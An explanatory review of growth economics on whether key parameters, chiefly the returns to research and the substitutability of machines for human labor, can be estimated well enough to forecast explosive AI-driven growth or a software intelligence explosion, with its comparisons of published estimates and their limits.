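# Can growth-model parameters be estimated well enough to forecast explosive AI-driven growth?

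## How growth models make advanced AI produce explosive growth

A growth model is a small set of equations for how an economy turns inputs into output, and how those inputs change over time. The usual inputs are labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology. Economists use growth models to explain why incomes rise and to project them decades ahead. When economists add an AI that can do most human work, many of these models yield explosive growth, meaning that gross world product (the output of the whole world economy) grows by at least 30% a year, compared with about 3% today.

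The world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% annual growth, and would double in under three years at 30%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) illustrates this speed with mobile phones. The first commercial mobile phone was sold in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken four years.

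Whether a growth model produces explosive growth depends mostly on two parameters: how much technology improves when research effort rises, and how easily machines replace human labor.

### Why growth has stayed near 2%

Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. A standard starting point for explaining this is the equation

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is technology. Economists measure A as total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is whatever output growth more capital or labor doesn't explain. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and a common value is about one third.

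With that value, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only 26%. Raising it another 26% takes another doubling, which requires twice as many new machines as the first. An office worker gets more done with a laptop, but nine more laptops add little because the worker isn't free to use them. Machines also wear out, and eventually replacing them takes all the investment. So capital alone can't keep incomes rising, and the steady 2% growth has to come from technology.

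Many models assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Semi-endogenous growth models attribute the improvement to research, with each further percentage gain taking more effort than the last. The key quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises by 1%. If r is 0.32, a figure from work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology about 25% above the path it would otherwise have followed. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3% a year. If the number stops growing, technological progress slows toward zero.

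On this account, the rich world has held its growth rate steady only by putting exponentially more people into research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full study behind the phone example, thinks an explanation of this kind is about 75% likely to be right. If it is, income growth should slow, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow and the share of people doing research can't rise forever. One projection Davidson cites has income per person growing by an average of 0.45% a year up to 2100.

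### What changes when machines can do the work

An input is accumulable if investing output produces more of it. Capital is accumulable, but labor in rich countries isn't, because people there don't have more children as they get richer. An AI that does human work would make labor accumulable too. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between capital and labor. If σ is below 1, the two are complements and whichever is scarce limits output, while if σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

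Suppose machines and workers count equally in production, so that Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. One unit of each produces an output of 1. If the number of machines then rises 100-fold with no added workers, the effect on output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and adding more machines can never raise it above 2. When σ is 2, output rises to about 30 and has no upper limit. The extra output can then be invested in more machines, so growth can continue without more workers.

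Economists set parameters like these by estimation or calibration. Estimation fits the model to data and gives a margin of error for the best-fitting values. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated a growth equation using 12,000 years of world output. Calibration takes the values from outside figures or chooses them so that the model matches a few facts. For example, an economist might set the exponent a equal to capital's share of national income. Nearly all the AI results below rely on calibration.

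### The ideas feedback loop

Davidson wrote his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss forecasts of an AI-driven growth explosion. His argument starts in prehistory. World growth took roughly 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Some growth economists explain the speed-up with a feedback loop: more ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Labor, capital and technology were all accumulable in that world, meaning that more output led to more of each. Doubling workers and machines doubles output, since new factories can use the same ideas as old ones. Doubling technology as well more than doubles output, so growth keeps getting faster.

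The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose (the demographic transition). From then on, more output made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterward, as the theory implies. AI could close the loop again. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that do any job a human can do, for less money. Output could then buy labor, which would produce ideas as well as goods, and growth would accelerate as it did before 1880, with robots instead of population growth expanding the workforce.

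The historical part of this argument is shaky, as Davidson acknowledges. The data before 1500 are too poor to rule out that growth was flat for thousands of years and then jumped once, around the industrial revolution. His best independent evidence for the loop is a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer on five regions that had no contact with one another for millennia. Their levels of technology in 1500 rank in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. That is suggestive, but five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia may have been ahead because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

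The AI half of the argument depends less on history. Davidson took models built for the twentieth century and worked out when growth in them accelerates without end. In one model, capital and labor both produce goods and do research. With r at about one third, growth in this model stays ordinary at capital's current 40% share of income and becomes explosive only once that share passes 75% in both activities. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) rises above 1 in both, this condition is easily met, even with a tenth of production tied to a fixed supply of land. Explosive growth in the model therefore requires machines that can take over nearly all of the work in both laboratories and factories, but it doesn't require a high r.

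In the study's conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. In an appendix, he estimates about 30%. There he assigns 45% to the arrival by 2080 of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do whatever a top human can do remotely, 80% to such AI having a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and 75% to there being no unforeseen bottleneck. These multiply to 27%, and he adds a little for causes other than AI. He writes that he might have said 15% or 60% on a different day. Only the 80% comes from growth models. Every economist in the survey he consulted thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average under 5% a year to 2100, though nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI.

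### Bottlenecks

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of the study, the economist Benjamin Jones declined to name a probability but called 30% growth "very unlikely". He distrusts the appeal to past accelerations. Growth once rose by about three percentage points, but this counts as a tenfold increase only if it started from 0.3%. If it started from zero, the ratio would be infinite. He also calculates that 25 years of 30% growth would make people 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is nearer 700), while the average American today is only about 100 times above the starvation line. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have ruled out 3% growth in the same way.

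Jones's main objection is that some tasks stay essential, so the slowest of these "weak links" limits output however fast the others improve. Farming used to make up about half of US output, but as farmers became much more productive, food became cheap and farming's share fell to a couple of percent. The cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth hasn't sped up. Self-driving cars would replace the driver, but more of them wouldn't get anyone across town sooner. Research has weak links too. An AI that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories has to wait for one.

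Davidson replied that incomes could rise a lot before such limits bind. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, world income per person would rise a hundredfold without any new kind of infrastructure. That rise equals 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Jones was unconvinced, since he saw no argument that AI would fix the weak property rights, corruption and conflict that are largely why poor countries stay poor.

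Jones and Davidson then estimated the bottleneck's effect and got very different results. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks and does nothing for the rest. Jones calculated that income rises by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output quadruples, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 2/3. Both described their parameter as the usual one. In Davidson's formula, a 50% gain would need a σ of about 0.37. A fairly small change in a number that neither man had measured is therefore the difference between about five years of 30% growth and a year and a half. By the end, their views were closer. Jones found a decade or so of 30% growth more plausible than a sustained run, and Davidson agreed that the longer the run, the less plausible it gets.

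### A condition for hyperbolic growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, boil the feedback loop down to one inequality. Once AI can stand in for workers, labor is just another kind of capital, and output is

Y = A · K^b

where b is the percentage by which output rises when all the machines, AI workers included, increase by 1%. Society spends part of its output on more machines and part on research. Now double both the machines and the research. The machines multiply output by 2^b, and the research eventually multiplies technology, and so output, by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(r+b). If r + b is greater than 1, output more than doubles, which pays for a bigger round of investment next time, and growth becomes hyperbolic: its rate rises so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

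Explosive growth requires r + b to exceed 1, so with r = 0.32, b has to exceed 0.68. If b is 0.9, the sum is 1.22, and each doubling of the inputs multiplies output by about 2.3, which meets the condition. If b is 0.6, the sum is 0.92, each doubling multiplies output by only about 1.9, and the feedback weakens with each round.

There is a decent argument that b should be close to 1. Copying every factory and the robots inside it should double output, except to the extent that production needs something nobody can copy, such as land or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu find that people have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land and use about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches it, so output could grow about a hundredfold before either becomes a limit. With b at 0.9, growth would still be explosive if r were as low as 0.11. The exact value of r therefore matters much less than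 whether the economy is fully automated.

The inequality can be used to predict whether growth will accelerate, but not how quickly. A sum of 1.01 satisfies it, yet growth could still take a very long time to reach 30%. No one expects infinite output either. Davidson responds that models often hold within a limited range, and that an economy could grow explosively for a good while before physics stopped it.

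### Explosive growth without new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does give a speed, and it drops technological progress altogether. Suppose technology stands still, but companies can build AI workers at some fixed cost each. Savings pay for AI workers and for the equipment they use, these produce more output, and part of that goes into savings. With labor accounting for 70% of production and US figures for workers and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year when

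cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. To price an AI worker they took one estimate of the computing power of a human brain, 10^15 operations per second, and divided it by what a dollar of chips could deliver. The answer was about $15,000. At that price the economy has to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have historically managed. At $50,000 it would have to save 46%. At $150,000 it would have to save everything and consume nothing.

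That last price is plausible, because the same calculation gives it if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the high end of the estimate used. The argument therefore depends on a quantity that is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Falling hardware prices would offset a factor of ten in a little over eight years if they kept halving about every two and a half years, as they had been. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from a surge in demand, and it treats depreciation as negligible. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, the savings rate has to double to about 40%, a level that some East Asian economies have reached.

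Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, from regulation to slow automation, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth by itself. They still put the odds at "about even", but they define those odds slightly differently in two places. In the introduction, the odds are that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by the end of the century; in the discussion, they are the odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. Both can be about even only if that automation is close to certain. They also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it isn't in his study. They are cautious because the forecast requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains". No economy has ever had accumulable labor and modern technology at the same time, so nobody has been able to test these equations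 under those conditions.

### One-time gains, faster growth and singularities

"Explosive" covers several quite different futures. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the theory without assigning probabilities, and Trammell and Korinek published the current version in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The main cases look like this:

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Result |
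| --- | --- | --- |
| Some tasks, with the rest human for good | σ between tasks below 1 | A one-time gain in output |
| Research only | r below 1 | A burst, then slow growth limited by population |
| All production | Land stays fixed, technology improves steadily | Steady growth at a much higher rate |
| All production | No fixed input, technology improves steadily | A growth rate that rises without limit, but no infinity at a finite date |
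| Research only | r above 1 | Hyperbolic growth (a singularity) |
| Production and research | r + b above 1 | Hyperbolic growth (a singularity) |

A one-time gain in output can still push growth above the 30% threshold for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if a tenth of tasks stay human and σ between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold as workers move into the remaining tasks. Growth is explosive if that gain takes less than about 17 years. With a quarter of tasks left and σ at 1/3, output rises eightfold, and growth is explosive only if the gain occurs within eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because it treats AI as infinitely productive at everything it automates. They also took their range for σ between tasks from studies of σ between capital and labor, which is a different quantity.

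When land is fixed, the growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of production. Trammell and Korinek use a share of 5%, so 1% technological progress gives 20% growth, compared with about 1.5% in today's economy. This growth is not a singularity and falls short of 30%, but the difference would matter little to most people living through it.

If only research is automated and production still depends on people, Trammell and Korinek find that, at r = 1/3, long-run growth in technology rises only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Before settling at that rate, technology could go through a large burst of growth. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every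 ten months. A burst of that size might also produce the machines that automate everything else, which would move the economy into the last row of the table.

All of this assumes that more research effort keeps producing faster progress. Trammell and Korinek also cover theories in which it doesn't, for instance because experiments have to happen one after another. In those theories, the growth rate of technology has a ceiling, however many virtual researchers are added. Past data can't easily settle which theory is right. This is an identification problem, meaning that the available data may not be able to distinguish one parameter value from another, even in principle. The figure r is the ratio of how strongly progress responds to extra researchers to how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate from Bloom and colleagues gives this ratio but doesn't distinguish between both quantities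 being large and both being tiny. If both are tiny, a sudden large increase in AI researchers would barely speed up progress.

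## Estimating the returns to research

Nearly every estimate of r starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's study) published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is technology, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to extra research at a given moment, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and r is λ/β. Economists can calculate r without knowing either exponent. If technology grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore

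r = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research input

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known estimates in 2020. They got the 0.32 used earlier for the US economy by a slightly more elaborate method than division. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) got 0.27 from the same data by dividing TFP growth of 1.41% a year by research input growth of 5.15% a year, both measured between 1948 and 2014.

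For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' figure is about 5. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7%. Ideas got harder to find here too, since each doubling came to need some 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. An r above 1 is compatible with that, as long as technology grows faster than the effort behind it. The two results differ by a factor of about 15, so it matters a great deal whether AI research is more like chipmaking or more like the economy at large. (A 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors links several research fields instead of choosing one.)

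### What the division takes for granted

Both growth rates are hard to measure. TFP estimates depend on how capital and labor are counted. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where one study found TFP growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 and another found roughly none, which would make r about zero.

Counting researchers is no easier. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by a researcher's wage, which they approximated with the earnings of men with at least four years of college. But graduates in 1949 were a different sort of worker from those in 2015. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2023 that the people who join research as it expands are less productive than those already there, so average quality falls and real research input grows more slowly than the count. If quality fell by 1% a year (an invented figure), input would have grown by about 4.15% a year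 instead of 5.15%, and r would rise from 0.27 to 0.34.

Research in one field also helps others. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't decide which research to count because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. They reported only the cases they trusted most. Even so, Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected in 2021 that reasonable changes to the measure of research input alter the findings, especially for chips.

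Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem when they fitted the full equation to Bloom's yearly US data. Their best value of r was 0.25, close to the original, but they couldn't reject the possibility that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research input has no effect on TFP. Research input and TFP are so closely correlated (0.974) that, for separating λ from β, the 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations. A test this weak would probably not reject λ = 0 even if research mattered, so the result isn't good evidence that research doesn't matter. But anyone using the estimates of 0.25 or 0.32 needs other grounds for believing that research drives productivity.

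### Twelve thousand years of output

In 2020 Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median date at which output becomes infinite in his fitted model is 2047.

Most of the ancient figures are rough population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence, so the early part of the curve partly reflects those assumptions. The fit also treats foragers, farming empires and industrial economies as a single process with fixed parameters. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. If growth took 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047, a rough calculation implies that growth should have reached 0.3% around 1380, 3% around 1980 and more than 9% by 2026, but it is still about 3%. Random shocks could explain some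 slow decades, but the demographic transition, which the curve leaves out, is a better explanation.

Even if the curve is right, r can't be estimated from it. The fit gives a single number for how strongly growth responds to output, which combines the effects of births, investment and research. Nobody can separate these effects in the older data, and data from after the demographic transition don't capture the whole feedback loop because births stopped rising with output.

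The curve supports a lower limit on r. Growth could have been hyperbolic only if r + b exceeded 1, with people in the role that AI workers would play. If land accounted for a third of production, b was two thirds and r was above one third. That limit would apply to farming and crafts over thousands of years, so it is a weak guide to the returns to modern laboratory research.

### Better statistics and scarcer data

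Erdil and colleagues compared four ways of estimating r. Division, which they call the naive method, needs only two growth rates, but its estimates can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Linear regression takes logarithms to make the equation nearly linear. It requires technology to improve in every period, so it can't be used with US total factor productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

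The third method, maximum likelihood, adds random shocks to Jones's equation and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. It works best when data are plentiful, but the estimates depend on the kind of shocks the researcher assumes. Bayesian estimation starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist, even a single growth rate. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the starting range, and nobody can check whether the equation fits.

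Their results were:

| Field | r by division | r by a fuller method | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming research has some effect |
| Chess software | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 90% range 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 90% range 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 90% range 1.3 to 6.9 |
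| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 90% range 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess result is the most informative because the data are by far the best. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, test proposed changes on a public network, so Erdil and colleagues had a daily count of tests as the input and 255 measurements of the engine's strength. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, but maximum likelihood gave 0.83. The choice of method therefore moved r from well above 1 to below it, even in a field where research input had a statistically detectable effect (p = 0.004). That effect could also be misleading, since volunteers may run more tests when the engine is already improving quickly.

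For each of the last four fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, and they measured research input by counting the people who published papers. The close agreement between the two columns for computer vision is a weak check because both numbers come from the same two growth rates.

### Software returns at AI companies

A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed, requires an r above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains why with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that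 takes 18, four researchers need four and a half. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and r is about 0.63. If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, so the equation reaches infinity after eight months, and r is about 1.7.

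Eth and Davidson's best guess for real AI software was an r of 1 to 4. They started from figures like the 1.4 for computer vision, then allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after a model's main training, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Because past progress had relied on growing computing power, they cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a scenario where computing power stays fixed. Each adjustment is a judgment, not a measurement, and the final range includes the threshold.

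Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill published new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They used counts of published papers as the input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the central values as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

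Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers, because counts of language research papers omit ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from computer vision. So they tried a second measure of input, based on staff and computing power at OpenAI.

The estimate of r depends heavily on this choice. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, a continuously compounded growth rate of 110%. Then r is 1 if research input also grows at 110%, and about 0.8 if input grows at 140%. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, also compounded continuously, are 85% annual growth for staff and 130% for spending on computing power. If staff were the only input counted, r would be 1.3. With computing power weighted at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, total input grew at about 115% and r is about 0.96.

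The 0.96 applies when staff and computing power grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only the number of AI researchers grows. With the same two-thirds weight on computing power, doubling the researchers raises total research input by only 26%, which cuts the effective r to a third. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the 0.96 falls to 0.32. Even the top of the range for language models falls to just under 1.1.

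This correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labor is exactly 1, but estimates of σ conflict. Eth and Davidson also point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If small experiments can reveal that much, researchers may not need many large ones.

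The growth rate of software is uncertain. A newsletter from Epoch AI, the research group behind Erdil and colleagues' survey, puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r generally assumed threefold growth. By the division method, switching from threefold to tenfold would by itself roughly double r.

But the newsletter gives a reason to think that the estimate of r is too high. In one set of experiments, the transformer design behind today's language models was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. A company that used the same design in ever larger runs would appear to make software progress without inventing anything. Taking both corrections into account, the newsletter concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely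 than its author had thought, though still possible.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from periods when people did the research. Chan and colleagues worked out what would follow if the same returns applied to AI. Across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At those values, if AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Eth, Davidson and Korinek are among the paper's co-authors, so it isn't independent support for their earlier work.

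The 17-month figure depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data can't determine. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic because researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and r were unchanged, the same calculation would give about 44 months, so even a correct estimate that r is above 1 can be a poor guide to speed.

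The AI workforce could also be far larger than anything in the data. Chan and colleagues estimate from the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate each day that the company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. Economists have tested Jones's equation on inputs that grow by a few percent a year. The equation has no limit on how much work can happen at once, so infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress in five minutes, as Ho and Whitfill point out.

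There are also reasons to expect higher returns from AI researchers. Most estimates measure training efficiency, the computing power needed to build a system of a given ability. When better training produces smarter researchers instead of more of them, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion. This could understate the gain, because many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can. Nobody has measured how many extra researchers a given increase in intelligence is worth.

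Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the equation's assumption of continuous feedback, because a real AI system has to finish training before it can help build its successor. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle shrinks rapidly toward zero, though progress could still be faster than exponential with a fixed cycle. Long training runs can currently take three months or more, but Eth and Davidson think that training times could shrink. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable system.

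A newer approach measures how much AI already helps the people who build it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or computing power. Each additional point on their index of AI ability, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and is rising.

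This is the closest thing to a direct test, because it uses AI's own contribution to research without treating an AI system as some number of extra people. But the 15% threshold still depends on how quickly better algorithms get harder to find, so the problems with β apply here too. In a July note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would replace some of the paper's guesses with data.

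## Estimating how easily machines substitute for human labor

Davidson and Benjamin Jones got such different answers about bottlenecks because they assumed different values of σ between tasks. Charles Jones, who devised the research equation in the last section, has since tried to measure the effect of weak links with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

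(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. About two thirds of US output pays for labor. If half of that pays for cognitive work, and AI takes over all of it, s is 1/3 and the gains are:

| σ between tasks | Output compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Software is about 2% of the US economy. Infinite productivity in software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

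The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything the displaced workers might do next. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at a σ of 0.3 is roughly estimated at about 1.5 times instead of 1.2, which is still modest given infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### The case for a σ of 0.3

Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3, partly because of a large literature on σ between capital and labor. They cite Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average of 0.3 in a 2022 review, Oberfield and Raval, who estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young, who estimates 0.4 to 0.5. These figures should be upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks its machines already do, and it can also give the machines new tasks. The capital-labor estimates include both responses, but σ between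 tasks includes only the first.

Economists interpret this literature differently. Nordhaus (2017) reviewed it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper on whether information technology was about to transform growth. He concluded that σ between capital and labor was close to 1 and that the data couldn't reliably distinguish it from 1. An upper limit of 1 would allow every row of the table.

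The second reason is that computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap and abundant earns a smaller share of income, as food did. Computers were also taking over new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the fall is decent evidence of complementarity. The decline may not last, though. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of short studies, includes a June 2026 finding that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. That figure measures investment, not the income computers earn, but companies are investing because they expect the income to follow.

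All of this evidence comes from machines that do a fixed set of jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) makes this point about Oberfield and Raval's estimates, which concern traditional capital. A combine harvester can't do office work when office work becomes the bottleneck, but a sufficiently general AI could. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, new ideas improve machines equally at all tasks.

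Data on AI itself don't yet help much. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) documents firms replacing labor with AI at a twentieth or less of the cost, but warns that this doesn't settle what happens to overall demand for labor. Such evidence is also compatible with a low σ between tasks, since Jones and Tonetti's model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task. A March 2026 paper on AI and wage inequality estimated σ between tasks at 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64, which is compatible with anything from perfect complements to strong substitutes.

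### Two simulations

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines had performed in each decade, which official statistics don't record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one. According to its answers, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

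From this rate they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The productivity of labor, as their model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at their work, so better machines must explain all of the growth in TFP. Machines account for only about 35% of costs, so they must have improved quickly to produce that growth.

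Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their robustness check shows that their results depend heavily on its accuracy. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in the software industry it would be negative.

In the simulations, new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and some of the extra output pays for more research. The first simulation keeps the 3.6-point gap, which assumes that AI continues past patterns. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people's incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. The second simulation gives every machine in the economy the 9.5-point advantage that Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches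 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. That simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if machines begin to improve that fast.

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If AI continues past patterns, growth eventually explodes in the first case, falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, and rises toward 19% a year in the third. But the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so more growth data can't solve this identification problem within a human lifetime. Jones and Tonetti chose the three cases as illustrations because the historical data don't support any one over the others.

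The 19% is fragile too. It depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

Here 0.5% is their assumption about how fast people improve at their own tasks. When the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. With an automation rate of 1.7%, output growth of 3% and σ at 0.3, Φ is just below 1. Raising σ to 0.35 increases Φ to 1.04, which implies explosive growth. Halving the automation rate instead lowers Φ to 0.57, which implies long-run growth of about 1.3% a year. The evidence on σ and the automation rate is too weak to rule out either change.

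### How fast automation has to be

Weak links slow growth in both simulations, but growth still explodes in the second when σ is 0.3. More generally, Davidson and co-authors find in their 2026 model of linked research fields that complementarity between tasks doesn't stop an explosion if each 1% rise in AI relative to human labor automates at least (1−σ)% of the remaining tasks.

To see why, suppose AI is so abundant that only the human tasks hold output back. If AI performs a fraction f of all tasks and every worker moves into the rest, the most the economy can produce is proportional to

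labor × (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, cutting the remaining tasks by 0.7% raises this limit by 1%. If each 1% increase in AI cuts the remaining tasks by that much, the limit rises as fast as the amount of AI and never binds. With σ at 0.5, a 0.5% cut would be enough.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, economic activity generates data that make machines more productive. Output can become infinite at a finite date even though tasks are complements, because machines eventually become good enough to replace people within each task.

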